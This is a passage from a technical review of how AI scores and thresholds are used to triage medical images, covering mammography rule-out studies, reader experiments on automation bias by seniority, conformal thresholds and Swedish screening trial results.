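Bernstein and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20. At 0.20, radiologists would have read only a quarter of the mammograms, but screening would have missed 141 of the 716 cancers they had found, or about one in five. At 0.05, it would have missed 30, or about one in 24.

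The rates look much less alarming because the study divides lost cancers by all the women ruled out. At the 0.20 threshold, 141 lost cancers among 85,220 women is 0.17%. An earlier preprint, *Triage with AI*, gave this rate as 0.017% in its abstract, ten times too low, although its count of 141 was correct. Negative predictive value, the share of ruled-out women without cancer, has the same weakness. It was 99.74% at that threshold, but ruling out women at random would have given 99.24%.

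The study calls 0.20 "mathematically optimal" because it gives the highest Youden index. By Smits's argument, maximizing the index at this prevalence means counting one missed cancer as equal to about 131 unnecessary readings. If a reading takes a minute, that equates a missed cancer with a little over two hours of a radiologist's time.

The estimate that the other threshold, 0.05, would lead to no additional missed cancers rests on an assumption. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers among the mammograms they would still read at this threshold. Bernstein and colleagues assumed that with fewer normal scans to read, radiologists would find 30% of these, or about 39, more than making up for the 30 lost. They present 30% only as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real gain, which would have to be at least 23% to make up for the loss. At 0.20, even a perfect radiologist could not make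 up for the loss, because the software had removed 141 cancers that radiologists had found, and only 66 missed cancers remained among the mammograms still to be read.

Mirai read only 2D images, whereas the radiologists also had 3D images for some women. A system that used both might miss fewer cancers. Bernstein and colleagues offer the calculation as a method for any system and do not recommend either threshold.

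### Normal chest X-rays

Ruling out a chest X-ray is harder to define, because "normal" means the absence of many diseases. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* used a product that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100, and defined normality as 100 minus the highest score. An X-ray with one high score therefore has low normality, even if the other nine scores are low. But an X-ray with an abnormality outside the ten, such as a broken rib, may still have high normality.

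They tested the manufacturer's default threshold, which is meant for detecting abnormalities, and a more conservative one with a specificity of 95%. A "positive" result here is a normal X-ray, so that specificity means the software wrongly clears 5% of abnormal X-rays. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, 1% to 20% of preventive chest X-rays are reported to show disease. At the conservative threshold, the software would wrongly clear ten X-rays in every 1,000 if 20% were abnormal, and one in every 2,000 if 1% were. Some of these missed X-rays may show only harmless changes, so a department would also need to know which abnormalities the software was missing.

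### Letting the system decide at both ends

Dutch researchers tested software that could either recall a woman or report a normal result without a radiologist, using 41,469 mammograms from the national screening programme in Utrecht. Lead researcher Sarah Verboom explains in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* that a model's probability of malignancy does not always show how certain it is, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. The team therefore added a measure of uncertainty and let the software decide alone only when it was certain enough. Two radiologists read the rest of the mammograms.

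Of the measures tried, the team chose the entropy of the average probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 at a probability of 50% and about 0.08 at either 1% or 99%. An entropy limit is therefore equivalent to two thresholds on p, equally far from 50%.

The team split the women into two equal groups, so that no woman's mammograms appeared in both. They chose the thresholds on one group and tested them on the other:

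| Per 1,000 mammograms | Two radiologists | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Mammograms read by radiologists | 1,000 | 619 |

The reading workload fell by 38% with almost no change in recalls or cancers detected. Among the mammograms on which the software was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, against 88.9% for the two radiologists. These mammograms probably included just under 80 cancers, so the difference is about three cancers. Both groups came from the same programme and the same years, so this test, like CARE-X's, can't show that the thresholds would work elsewhere.

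The software alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also check the software's recalls. This would add little work, since nearly all the time saved comes from the lower threshold. The software alone would recall about 4.5 of every 1,000 mammograms, so radiologists would read about 62.4% of mammograms instead of 61.9%.

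### Replacing one of two readers

Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, with a third settling disagreements. Software can replace one of the two, so that at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, simulated this on 257,671 Danish mammograms, using a later version of Transpara as the first reader.

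They tried two thresholds on the software's 0-to-10 scale. At 9.57 the software had the same sensitivity as the average first reader (63.7%), and at 9.71 it had the same specificity (97.8%).

| | Two radiologists | AI at 9.57 and one radiologist | AI at 9.71 and one radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 2,041 | 1,509 | 1,555 | 1,522 |
| Recall rate | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Sent to a third reader | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

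The lower threshold found 46 more cancers. The PPVs in the study imply that it also led to about 1,700 more recalls, an increase of roughly 25%, or nearly 40 for each extra cancer. At the higher threshold, neither the recall rate nor the number of cancers found changed significantly. The two thresholds are only 0.14 points apart, so a department that rounded the threshold to one decimal place could noticeably change its recall rate.

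The two thresholds require almost the same reading time. Two radiologists, plus a third reader for disagreements, carry out about 203 readings per 100 mammograms. With the software, that falls to 105 at the lower threshold and 104 at the higher. The main drawback of the lower threshold is that more women are called back for tests.

The totals also don't show which cancers were found. At the lower threshold, the simulated process missed 54 cancers that the original readers had found, and flagged 130 that had been diagnosed only between screening rounds. The missed cancers are well documented, but the gains are less certain because nobody examined those women further at the time, and more tests might not have found the cancer. The researchers also had to simulate the third reader's decision when the software created a new disagreement. They assumed the same accuracy as in past disagreements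 between two radiologists, but disagreements with software may be harder or easier to settle.

### Deciding which cases to refer

A hospital can also start from the reliability it wants and work out which scores meet it. Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes SA-ROC, a 2026 method in which the user sets one reliability target for ruling disease out and another for ruling it in. Scores that meet neither target form a "gray zone" for human review.

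The researchers applied SA-ROC to two FDA-cleared cancer screening products. Under the strictest safety requirement, the product with the better standard performance figures was less safe. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. One model scores 98 of 100 cancers above every healthy scan and the other two below every healthy scan. Its area under the curve is 0.98, but it can't rule out a single healthy scan without missing both low-scoring cancers. Another model spreads all 100 cancers evenly among the higher-scoring half of the healthy scans. Its area under the curve is only 0.75, but it can rule out half of the healthy scans without missing a cancer.

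Developers have tried to catch such confident errors by training several networks and referring the cases on which they disagree. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) used five networks to classify ultrasound images of thyroid nodules as cancerous or not. It measured disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the networks' average probability minus the average of their separate entropies. If every network gives a 50% probability of cancer, mutual information is zero because the predictions are identical. In an ensemble where half the networks give 10% and half give 90%, the average is still 50%, but mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

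The system referred an image to a radiologist if disagreement was too high or the probability was middling. Otherwise, it suggested no biopsy when the probability was low and recommended one when it was high.

The system referred 31.1% of 5,000 images, recommended biopsy for 60.0% and suggested no biopsy for 8.9%. The no-biopsy group included only 14 of the 3,574 cancers, or 0.4%. But the group had just 443 images, so 3.2% of them showed cancer, above the 2% limit the researchers had used to choose the lower threshold. That percentage should be lower in a clinic, where cancer would be far less common than in this collection.

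Sadib and colleagues chose the thresholds separately in five rounds, each time on 400 images set aside for this purpose. The lower threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.38. On average, only about 35 of the 400 images fell into the no-biopsy group, so a single cancer in that group would exceed the 2% limit. The threshold therefore depended largely on the lowest score given to any cancer.

Disagreement also predicted errors less well than the average probability alone. When the researchers instead referred the images whose average was closest to 50%, the share of cancers in the no-biopsy group fell from 0.39% to 0.14%, with nearly the same number of referrals. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, ranking cases by distance from 50% gives the same order as ranking them by the entropy of the average, the kind of measure the Dutch team chose.

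The researchers then applied fixed thresholds to 614 images from another collection. The system referred 83.7% of them as unfamiliar or unclear, but its confidence was still too high for some of the rest. It recommended biopsy for 94, of which 22 were benign, giving a PPV of 76.6% against a target of 95%. Referral limited the errors caused by the change of images, but it also took away most of the time the system was meant to save.

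### Guarantees for each class

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past cases to set thresholds with a guaranteed average error rate. For rule-out, a hospital can rank the scores of n past cancers not used in training. If it sets the threshold at the kth lowest score, the chance that the next cancer will score below it is at most k/(n + 1).

To miss no more than 1% of cancers on average, a hospital with 199 past cancers can set its threshold at the second-lowest of their scores, and one with 99 must use the lowest. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies, and radiologists have to read every scan. The guarantee assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones, but it doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. Because the 1% limit is an average over many samples, an individual hospital's threshold may miss more.

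The guarantee has to apply to cancers separately, because a system that labeled every mammogram in the Mirai study normal would have been wrong only 0.76% of the time, which is within an overall limit of 1%.

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, found a milder version of this problem in clinical text. They tested compressed language models that accepted or rejected information extracted from patient case descriptions and passed doubtful decisions to the full-sized version. A single threshold for all decisions was meant to limit disagreement between the two versions to 5% of the decisions the compressed model kept. Overall disagreement stayed within that limit, but for one model it reached 17.4% among the rejections.

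Setting separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections solved the problem by referring more cases. Three of the eleven models had to refer every rejection. Two had made too few rejections to support a guarantee, and the third disagreed with its full-sized version too often. Even when a model agrees with its full-sized version, both can be wrong.

Lazem and Teahan's limits are set by the model's decision rather than the patient's true condition. In rule-out, a similar limit would control the share of cleared scans that show cancer, while the conformal threshold above controls the share of cancers that the system clears. In the thyroid study, those shares were 3.2% and 0.4% respectively, so a hospital must decide which one to guarantee a limit on.

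### "No cancers missed"

Several studies report a threshold that would have saved radiologists a lot of reading without missing any cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* cites one in which 60% of mammograms would have needed no radiologist, and no cancers that screening would otherwise have detected would have been missed. Such results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the threshold.

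Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, tested a system from New York University on 19,684 examinations, which included 128 breasts with cancer. They set the threshold at the lowest score of any examination with cancer. This ruled out 43.8% of examinations and 31.7% of unnecessary recalls without missing any cancers. But, as in the earlier example with five patients, a threshold chosen this way can't miss a case in the data used to choose it, so a worse model would also have missed no cancers but ruled out fewer examinations.

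The number of cancers shows how high the true miss rate could be. If a threshold misses a share m of all cancers, the chance of seeing no misses among n cancers is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The same limit applies when researchers set the threshold at the lowest score among their n cancers. The true miss rate exceeds m only if all n scored above the value that a share m of all cancers fall below, and the chance of that is again (1 − m)ⁿ. The expected miss rate in new patients is 1/(n + 1), by the conformal rule with k = 1.

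| Cancers in the data | Expected miss rate in new patients | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If the 128 breasts are treated as separate cases, the New York threshold should miss about 0.8% of cancers in similar women and could plausibly miss 2.3%. In a programme that would otherwise detect 600 cancers a year, that means about five missed cancers, and possibly 14. This may be acceptable in exchange for 44% less reading. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold misses less than 1% of cancers takes at least 299 cancers with no misses, or about 50,000 screening mammograms if six in every 1,000 show cancer.

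Even a threshold chosen on separate data needs to be tested on many cancers. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a system whose threshold was set on validation data with a target sensitivity of 99%. Radiology Business' *Semiautonomous AI shows potential to reduce false positives* reports that such a system cut reading by 42% and callbacks by 31% in a test on 11,592 US mammograms. Only 101 of those mammograms showed cancer. At 99% sensitivity, the system would be expected to miss one of them, and one miss in 101 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 5.4%.

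Park and colleagues later used their system in 18 clinics, with radiologists still reading every mammogram. They set a similar threshold for each breast, just below the lowest score of any breast with cancer in the test data, and added a small safety margin. Radiologists recalled 1,090 women whose breasts had both scored below the threshold, and four of them had cancer. Park and colleagues divide four by 1,090 and report a false-negative rate of 0.37%, but that rate should be the share of all cancers that were missed. If cancer was as common as in the test data, the 40,603 examinations would have included about 260 cases, and four would be about 1.5% of them. Any cancers in low-scoring women whom radiologists did not recall would raise that figure.

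## Reader experiments on wrong alerts and the reader's seniority

Retrospective tests of rule-out assume that radiologists read the remaining scans the same way they did without the software. Reader experiments test whether AI advice changes how people read. In these experiments, radiologists read scans with known diagnoses, some with correct advice, some with wrong advice and often some with none. Researchers can then count how many answers the wrong advice changed and compare the counts for junior and senior radiologists.

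### Wrong advice and inexperienced readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides follow-up. Each mammogram came with a BI-RADS category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
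|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were about equally accurate. When they were wrong, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points among the least experienced readers and 37 among the most experienced. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Seniority matters more overall when the AI is wrong more often. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the least experienced would average 62% correct and the most experienced 71%. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong and readers reacted the same way, the averages would be 77% and 80%.

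The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary use. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, and a real product that gave wrong advice 30% of the time might not stay in use for long. Dratsch and colleagues also put the correct and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so readers may have made some of the errors even without advice.

Readers can also choose the wrong category and still make the right management decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation with radiology residents. When the AI was right, early-stage residents chose the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers but the correct management for 92%. Misleading advice nearly halved their diagnostic accuracy on cancers. It did not have this effect on advanced residents, who had completed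 a dedicated breast imaging rotation, so readers may not need 15 years of practice to resist bad advice.

In a Munich experiment, nine radiologists each read 20 scans of the brain's arteries both with and without real AI software (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*). The software had marked a false aneurysm on ten of the scans and only real ones on the other ten. In the table, the first figure is without AI and the second is with it. The last column shows how often readers rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not present", out of 30 ratings per group.

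| Readers, three in each group | Sensitivity per aneurysm | Specificity | False marks confidently dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, 6 to 12 months in neuroradiology | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% | 19 → 7 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% | 18 → 14 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% | 19 → 19 |

The residents gained the most from the software and were also the easiest to mislead. Their fall in specificity could have been due to chance, but the change in their ratings of the false marks almost certainly was not. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false marks with the software and 9 without it. The neuroradiologists recommended slightly fewer.

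A reader can also act on an alert without believing it. Two of the radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Greater suspicion also doesn't always change a decision. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), residents gave higher likelihood scores with AI, but the categories they assigned did not change significantly.

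### Does experience predict who benefits?

The largest of these experiments found no link between radiologists' experience and their benefit from AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist read 60 cases. Most read half with AI and half without, and 33 read every case both ways. For each case, the radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. The error was the distance between this estimate and a reference probability.

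AI reduced some radiologists' average error by up to 1.4 points and increased others' by up to 1.3. Without AI, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would benefit, based on whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging or had used AI tools before. The group they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the group they expected to gain less improved by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated the two groups by 0.83 points.

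Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict the benefit either. Yu and colleagues found a strong association when they used the same cases to measure radiologists' skill and their improvement, but it almost disappeared when they used separate sets of cases. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases will tend to do better on a second reading, even if the AI is useless, so using the same cases for both measurements makes weak readers seem to gain more.

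That error can't explain the larger gains among juniors in several studies that group readers by rank. A systematic review by Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled 23 reader studies and found that AI raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. Thirteen studies had results for individual readers at different levels of experience, and the less experienced readers gained more in several of them. But Zhao and colleagues warn that many of these studies had only one reader in some experience groups.

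In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), sensitivity rose with AI from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior residents, from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior residents and from 68.5% to 70.5% among consultants. Senior residents gained the most, so the benefit did not fall steadily with rank. The consultants' gain could have been due to chance, but that doesn't prove they gained less than the junior residents, because the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap.

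Other evidence doesn't fit a simple rule. The meta-analysis *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists reading 3D mammograms. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. They were senior in their own field, but interpreting X-rays is not their specialty.

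Years of practice can therefore poorly measure skill at a particular task. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which 60 general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and 35 breast specialists had 11. The vendor's account, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), reports that AI raised the generalists' cancer detection from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations, comparable to the specialists' rate with the same software. Setting thresholds by years of practice would have meant treating the generalists as the more expert group.

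The results may conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of all the AI's predictions, right and wrong. If juniors gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice, the two differences can cancel out in the average. The Munich residents showed both effects. They also had at most a year of neuroradiology, while Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at six years of experience. Juniors and seniors can therefore respond very differently to a particular alert even when the average effect is near zero, and the choice of threshold depends on those responses.

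AI doesn't remove the gap in skill between readers. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who read better without AI generally read better with it too. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that, after adjusting for the type of scan, juniors with AI did worse than seniors with AI.

### False alerts and missed cases

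Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. False alerts mislead readers who comply too readily, and missed cases are dangerous when readers take the lack of an alert to mean nothing is wrong.

Reliance on AI was the larger problem in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten British breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial software that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their seniority did not protect them from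 relying on the software.

The false marks did not cause more false recalls, and the readers' specificity on those 14 mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. This may be because the software displays a score with each mark, and a low score next to a suspicious area persuaded some readers to dismiss the area. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a normal mammogram that had two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area without AI, but only two did with it.

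The order of the readings is another possible explanation. Everyone read without AI first, and if readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen. Sensitivity on the cancers that the software marked would help to tell these explanations apart. The eye-tracking results fit reliance on the software, but the differences were small. On the cancers the software missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without.

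Another eye-tracking study shows how the same habit can help. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms had a 4% higher area under the ROC curve with AI, but no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) calls this a more efficient search, but it is more efficient only if the cancer is in an area the software has marked.

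Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors choose thresholds to minimise missed cases, because readers may dismiss false marks. But they advise against adding more marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A vendor would need a better model, not just a lower threshold, to satisfy both recommendations.

Yu and colleagues found that overestimates did more harm than underestimates. On average, radiologists' errors grew by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but shrank by 2.7 points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. Predictions more than 80 points off were rare and were all overestimates. They increased errors by nearly 17 points, enough to cancel the benefit of about 25 predictions that were less than 20 points off.

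The two experiments used different displays. Yu and colleagues showed a probability for every finding, so readers had a prediction to consider even when it was low. In the mammography experiment, a missed cancer had no mark to prompt a second look. Yu and colleagues also warn against using these figures to infer how radiologists think, because the AI's errors were confounded with other factors, such as how likely the disease was to begin with. Together, the experiments don't show whether false alerts or missed cases harm a reader's judgement more in general.

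### Rare disease and limits on recall

In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, about half of the images showed cancer on average. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand also used equal numbers of women with and without cancer in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024). Cancer is far rarer in screening. Readers who expect disease may be quicker to suspect it and may trust an alert more than they would after weeks of mostly false alerts. Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct AI findings before the test to build trust.

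Readers can behave differently in a laboratory than in the clinic. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) gave five experienced breast radiologists 200 mammograms, 20 of them with cancer. With no limit on recalls, the readers recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women, compared with the 10% that Australian guidance suggests for a first screening. The researchers suggest that the readers may have expected more cancers than usual, and they knew that no real patient would return for tests.

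The radiologists then reread the same mammograms twice, at least two months apart, with a limit of 30 recalls and then 20. The table gives the median results.

| Recall limit | Cancers recalled, of 20 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 81% |
| 30 women (15%) | 13 | 92% |
| 20 women (10%) | 11 | 95% |

Going from no limit to 30 recalls avoided roughly six false recalls for each extra cancer missed, while going from 30 to 20 avoided about four. The recalls that readers gave up last were more likely to involve cancer than those they gave up first, as happens when a model's threshold is tightened.

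The median area under the ROC curve also fell, from 0.84 to 0.75. This could have happened even if readers were no worse at recognising cancer, because they gave confidence scores only to lesions on mammograms they recalled. With the limit, they recalled fewer mammograms, so more had no score. A separate measure that accounts for where readers marked the lesions showed no significant change.

A recall limit can also make AI alerts less useful, because readers who have used up their recalls can accept another alert only by dismissing a case they already found suspicious. If a hospital lowers the software's threshold without raising the recall limit, readers may therefore dismiss most of the extra alerts.

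### Deriving a threshold by seniority

The effect of an alert depends on what the reader would do without it. Suppose the patient has the disease with probability p. Let m be the chance that the reader would miss it unaided, and a the chance that the reader would accept the correction after an alert. If the patient is healthy, let f be the chance that a false alert misleads the reader. A true correction is worth V, a misled reading costs H, and checking the alert costs t in the same units. The alert breaks even when:

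p × m × a × V = (1 − p) × f × H + t

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p = (f × H + t) / (m × a × V + f × H)

The following values are invented. Let V = 100, H = 10 and t = 0.2. The last column is explained below.

| Reader | m | a | f | Threshold | Threshold if silence causes extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 6% | 4% |
| Senior | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 10% | 3% |
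| Junior who is easily misled | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 13% | 9% |

The first junior should get alerts at a lower probability than the senior, because the junior misses more disease and accepts more corrections. But if false alerts mislead the junior 25% of the time instead of 10%, the junior's threshold rises to 13%, which is above the senior's. The two thresholds are equal when false alerts mislead the junior about 17% of the time.

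The formula assumes that when the software raises no alert, readers do as well as they would without the software. The experiment by Taib and colleagues casts doubt on this. Let r be the share of diseased cases that a reader would have found unaided but overlooks because the software raised no alert. An alert prevents these misses too, so m × a becomes m × a + r. If r is 0.1 for every reader, the thresholds fall to those in the last column. The senior's threshold falls the most, to below the first junior's. If the absence of an alert also prevents some false recalls, the thresholds would rise again.

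The Munich aneurysm experiment can supply rough values for m, a and f. The residents missed 31% of aneurysms without AI and none with it, so m is 0.31 and a is 1. Their specificity fell by 15 percentage points, so f is 0.15 and the threshold is 5% with the same invented costs. If an unnecessary MRI counts as a misled reading, f is 0.4, because the 30 false marks led to 12 extra recommendations, and the threshold rises to 12%. The neuroradiologists missed 6% without AI and 3% with it, and false marks did not lower their specificity. Their threshold would be 7%, between the two figures for residents.

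These estimates come from three readers per group, and the neuroradiologists' improvement amounts to one aneurysm found by one reader. The residents' threshold also depends on whether an unneeded MRI does as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. If it does less harm, H should be lower.

A department also can't treat m, a and f as fixed traits of a reader. Faint disease is hard for both people and software to detect, so m is probably higher for diseased cases with low scores. A lower threshold also adds more false alerts than true ones, which may make readers less willing to accept the next correction. Checking time also varies with seniority. With AI, residents in Munich took 164 seconds per scan and neuroradiologists took 118, although a minute of a neuroradiologist's time may be worth more.

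None of these experiments gave junior and senior readers different thresholds. They are evidence that seniority can change the effect of an alert, but not that separate thresholds would improve care. An experiment could test whether they would by randomly assigning junior and senior readers to a higher or lower threshold on the same cases.

Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response to AI on representative cases instead of guessing it from experience. That would avoid treating a generalist with 19 years' experience as an expert in mammography, but it takes many readings. Measuring an f of 10% to within five percentage points requires a reader to respond to about 140 false alerts.

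### Reading first and asking a senior

A department can change how readers respond to alerts without changing the threshold, for instance by having them record an opinion before they see the AI's. Pesapane (2026), in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends this to trainees as the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings with the image, and others saw them only after giving a provisional diagnosis. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their first answers. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful.

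Reading first therefore seems to reduce both a and f. If it halved both for the easily misled junior in the table, the threshold would rise only from 13% to 14%. False alerts would cause half as many errors, but the junior would also accept only half as many corrections. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right. Readers who gave their opinion first were also less likely to want a colleague's view when they disagreed with the AI, so a department may need a rule for such cases.

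One option is to send disagreements to a senior. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a French study of head injuries, provides relevant figures. After midnight, residents reported scans without seeing the AI's results, and a senior radiologist checked them in the morning. Among 164 night scans, 21 showed a bleed. The residents missed three, two of which the AI had detected. The paper gives a combined sensitivity of 95.2% and specificity of 99.3% for residents with AI, but the researchers calculated these figures from separate readings, in effect assuming that residents would accept both corrections and dismiss all the AI's extra false alerts.

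The accuracy figures published for the same data imply that the residents and the AI disagreed on eight to ten of the 164 scans. If those scans had been routed to a senior on call, the senior would have read about two a month over the five-month study and could have found two of the three missed bleeds before morning. The residents and the AI both missed the third, so it would still have waited. Three missed bleeds are too few to predict how well this would work elsewhere.

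Routing alerts to a senior can also justify a lower threshold than showing them to a junior. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a junior misses 30% of cases and a senior who checks an alert would find 80% of the missed cases. If false alerts mislead the senior 2% of the time and the senior's checking time is weighted at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the threshold is about 3%. The junior never sees the alert, so a false one can't mislead them. But this method requires a senior who has time to check the alerts.

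*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that pairs of readers in the UK agree more often when the more experienced one reads first. The study found no harm to the service, but a junior reader who already knows a senior's opinion may provide a weaker check.

Showing both readers the same AI output could weaken the check further. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), radiologists read X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. AI raised their agreement from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. When at least five of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases, and most of the AI's errors in those cases were missed fractures. A department that routes disagreements to a senior should therefore record the junior's opinion before showing the AI's, so that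 the junior can't just agree with it.

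## Prospective trials and programmes in breast screening

Screening programmes have now used AI scores on hundreds of thousands of women, with real recalls, and one trial followed its participants for two years.

### One reader or two in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists would read it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the whole trial.

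One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before switching on the marks. The team used another threshold, 9.8, to identify roughly the highest-scoring 1% of mammograms, and asked radiologists to recall women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

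The table covers the AI group at the interim analysis reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. It leaves out 306 mammograms that the software failed to score.

| Score | Readers | Marks shown | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
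| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, outside the top 1% | Two | Yes | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, top 1% | Two | Yes | 490 | 136 | 3.6 |

At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find each cancer in the lowest band. A second reader would find fewer cancers per hour, because the first has already found some. For scores of 8 and 9, the first reading takes about four hours per cancer, so a second reader might be worthwhile there. MASAI doesn't show how many more cancers a second reader would have found.

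The team allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone, which excluded one of the 16. This rule restricted who could read a case alone and did not set the threshold.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False-positive recalls | 772 | 765 |
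| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

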